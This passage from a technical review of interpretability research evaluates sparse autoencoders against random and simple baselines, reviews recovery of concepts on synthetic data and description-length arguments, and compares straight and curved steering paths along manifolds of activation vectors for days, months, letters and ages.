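The editing result is weaker than it looks because atoms can still learn a lot under the 0.80 limit. If an atom starts in a random direction $r$ and a concept has a perpendicular direction $f$, both unit vectors, the atom can become $0.8r + 0.6f$, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. Random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with each other. When the atoms couldn't move at all, the editing score fell to 0.56.

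In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, the editing scores were close together because even the ordinary SAEs hardly worked. They scored 0.51 to 0.53, and the random versions mostly scored about 0.49. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, since it changes no intended facts and leaves all the others alone.

Ordinary SAEs scored significantly higher than random versions on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21, and on editing in 20. Each comparison had only three seeds per version, so those without a significant difference may have had too few runs to detect one. But explained variance, the only one of the three scores that always separated learned dictionaries from random ones, provides little evidence about whether the learned atoms are right.

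### Data with known concepts

Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as concepts, and made each data point by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. The SAEs had the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When all the concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 concepts had a cosine above 0.8 with any atom.

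A large dictionary can reconstruct the data fairly well without containing any of the true concepts, as a rough calculation shows. If a dictionary has 3,200 random atoms unrelated to the concepts, the 20 atoms closest to any given vector in this space have an average cosine of about 0.28 with it. When we add these atoms, their components along the vector accumulate, while the other components mostly cancel. The sum has a cosine of about 0.8 with the vector, so when scaled to the right length it explains about $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the vector's squared length.

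When some concepts were much more frequent than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. These percentages may not carry over to language models. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its random versions were again competitive with the trained one.

Results on artificial data also change a lot with the settings. Choi and colleagues' TopK SAEs recovered 3,072 equally common concepts well but failed with 9,216. In these experiments, agreement between seeds tracked recovery closely, with a correlation of 0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for latents. This suggests that agreement is a useful substitute for recovery on real models, where we can't measure recovery directly. However, the concepts in these experiments occurred independently. When one concept implies another, absorption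 could lead every run to the same wrong atom, and agreement would be high despite the error.

Artificial data can also include curved shapes, such as the doughnuts and Möbius strips in Goodfire's benchmark. But these tests show only how a method performs if activation vectors are built the way the researchers assumed.

### The shortest description

Sparsity isn't a fair way to compare decompositions with different units, since one active block holds more information than one active latent. Fel and colleagues compared block sizes by description length, which measures every decomposition in bits. The best decomposition is the one that needs the fewest bits in total.

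The result depends on how much data we have. Suppose a concept fills a circle of radius 1 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and we want every error to be at most 0.1. We could use 32 atoms with one active at a time, which takes 5 bits per point to record which one. Or we could use a block of two atoms and record two coordinates, which takes about 7.7 bits at this accuracy. At 16 bits per number, each atom costs 65,536 bits to store. If we divide that cost among all the points, the totals per point are:

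| Points on the circle | 32 single atoms | One block of two atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 26.0 bits | 9.0 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 7.1 bits | 7.8 bits |
| 10,000,000 | 5.2 bits | 7.7 bits |

The block gives a shorter description for small datasets and the single atoms for large ones, though the circle is the same. A third description, which uses the block but also records that the points lie on a circle, is at least as short as both at every size. It needs only the angle, which takes 5 bits. Description length can therefore favour the true shape, but only if someone has proposed a code that uses it. It also measures only how compactly we can describe the activation vectors. The vectors of a random network have a shortest description too, and it needn't correspond to anything that a later layer computes.

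### Comparison with simpler tools

If SAE latents are close to the model's own concepts, they might help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with 113 classification datasets and activation vectors from Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the activation vectors.

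To avoid choosing methods by their test scores, the researchers picked the best method for each dataset on validation data and then measured it on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. An SAE probe did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did worse on average when labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data. For example, a latent for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on French translations of them.

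How often SAE probes outperform ordinary probes depends heavily on the baseline. When both used only the last token, SAE probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes used each latent's maximum over the whole text, they did better on 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only one token. After Kantamneni and colleagues added an ordinary probe that also used the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

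There is a similar dispute about steering. Wu and colleagues' benchmark *AxBench* (2025) is subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". But in Zhu and colleagues' refusal experiments, every SAE came within three points of steering with a difference of averages.

Neither kind of benchmark directly tests whether the atoms are real. As Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, even the model's true concepts might give a probe only a small advantage. A probe with labels can combine all the dimensions in whatever way suits the task, and it can use information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Poor results do count against using a latent as a reliable detector, and absorption is one reason to expect such results.

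The main defence of SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to label, which a probe can't do because someone has to choose its labels first. Choi and colleagues note that SAEs need no predefined vocabulary, and point to their use in looking for hidden biases and for candidate factors in medical data.

Kantamneni and colleagues found some support for this defence. One latent was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset labels as grammatical. Logistic regression trained on the dataset's labels also exposed such errors, but the latent was much more accurate on the sentences that appeared to be mislabelled, presumably because the SAE had never learned from the wrong labels. The corrected labels came from a vote of three language models, which disagreed with the dataset on 25% of sentences. Human judges had disagreed with it on only 13%, so some of the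 corrected labels may be wrong.

Concept discovery is harder to score than classification because nobody has a complete list of the concepts to find. A concept suggested by an SAE still needs a test that doesn't depend on the SAE, such as new labelled examples or an intervention.

### Straight and curved paths

Wurgaft and colleagues' steering experiments on days, months, letters and ages test a shape instead of a dictionary. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activation vectors at layer 28 for each correct answer. They reduced these averages to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve $s(u)$ through them in order. To steer from one average, $h_0 = s(u_0)$, to another, $h_1 = s(u_1)$, they compared two paths:

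$$\text{straight: } (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1 \qquad\quad \text{curved: } s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

At 50 points along each path, they replaced the activation vector and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers. They also fitted a curve through the average probabilities that the model produces without steering. The distance between an output $p$ and a natural output $q$ on this second curve is

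$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}.$$

This distance is zero if the two outputs are identical. If each natural output puts nearly all its probability on one day, an output split equally between Tuesday and Friday is at a distance of about $-\log\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.35$ from the nearest natural output. The table gives the total distance along each path, and a lower total means a more natural path.

| Concept | Straight path | Curved path |
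|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path has a built-in advantage because, on the way from Tuesday to Friday, it passes through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, where we already know that the model gives natural answers. A path made of straight steps from each day to the next would share this advantage, making it a useful third case. If it did as well as the curved path, the order of the days would matter more than the curvature between them.

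Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, starting from a path of natural outputs and searching for activation vectors that would produce it. These vectors followed the fitted activation curve more closely than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for days and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This is better evidence because the search objective didn't include the curve. But they searched only the 32 directions in which the natural vectors vary most, which favoured vectors close to natural ones.

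The results also hold for a surface the model can't have memorised. The researchers placed arbitrary words on a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk between neighbouring words. The activation vectors formed a curved sheet. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet changed only the predicted row or only the predicted column. Steering along a straight path again made the prediction jump between distant positions.

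They also trained a small video model on Mountain Car, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. Straight steering between two positions produced frames with a blurred or ambiguous car, while curved steering moved the car smoothly up the hill. These frames are stronger evidence than the correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation and output curves. That correlation means little because the researchers calculated the output probabilities from the distances between activation vectors, so the two curves were bound to be similar.

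All of this requires knowing the concept's values and their order. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, drop part of that requirement. They train a small network to map activation vectors to points, so that two points are far apart when the model's output probabilities are very different. A straight line between two points then corresponds to a curved path between activation vectors. The method needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven days, but not their order or a label for each prompt.

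On the same four tasks, it gave the target answer 1.4 to 5.7 times as much probability at the end of the path as the better of the two earlier methods. Its outputs along the way were 12 times more natural for days and 2.4 times more natural for months, but less natural for letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a useful approximation to a smooth manifold can be learned, not that a true one exists in the model.

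### Does the model use the geometry or tolerate it?

The later layers of a model will compute an output from any vector we insert. If the output is natural, the vector was close enough to natural ones in the ways those layers depend on. That doesn't mean the model would have followed the same path on its own. With days, the label-free method produced more natural outputs than the fitted curve did, so natural outputs can't identify a unique curve. Csordás and colleagues had a similar problem. Changing scaled token vectors worked even in a network that stored each position in its own subspace.

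The choice of layer also limits what an intervention can show. Wurgaft and colleagues grouped activation vectors by the correct answer and replaced them at layer 28 of 32, when the model has probably finished most of the calculation. The experiment can therefore show that the answer lies on a curve that the last layers can read, but not that the model adds four days to Monday by moving around a circle. They leave steering the intermediate quantities in the calculation to future work.

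To test whether the model uses the circle to add, we would have to change the starting day before the model does the addition. If the model adds by rotation, turning Monday's point by one seventh of a circle should move the answer one day later, whether the question adds two days or five. Engels and colleagues' interventions in early layers come closer to this test, but a model that looked up each answer in a table would also pass it. Gurnee and colleagues' study of line breaks provides the missing kind of evidence, because it identifies attention heads that turn the curve representing character counts. That evidence comes from the model's own weights acting on natural activation vectors, so the model's tolerance of inserted vectors can't explain it.
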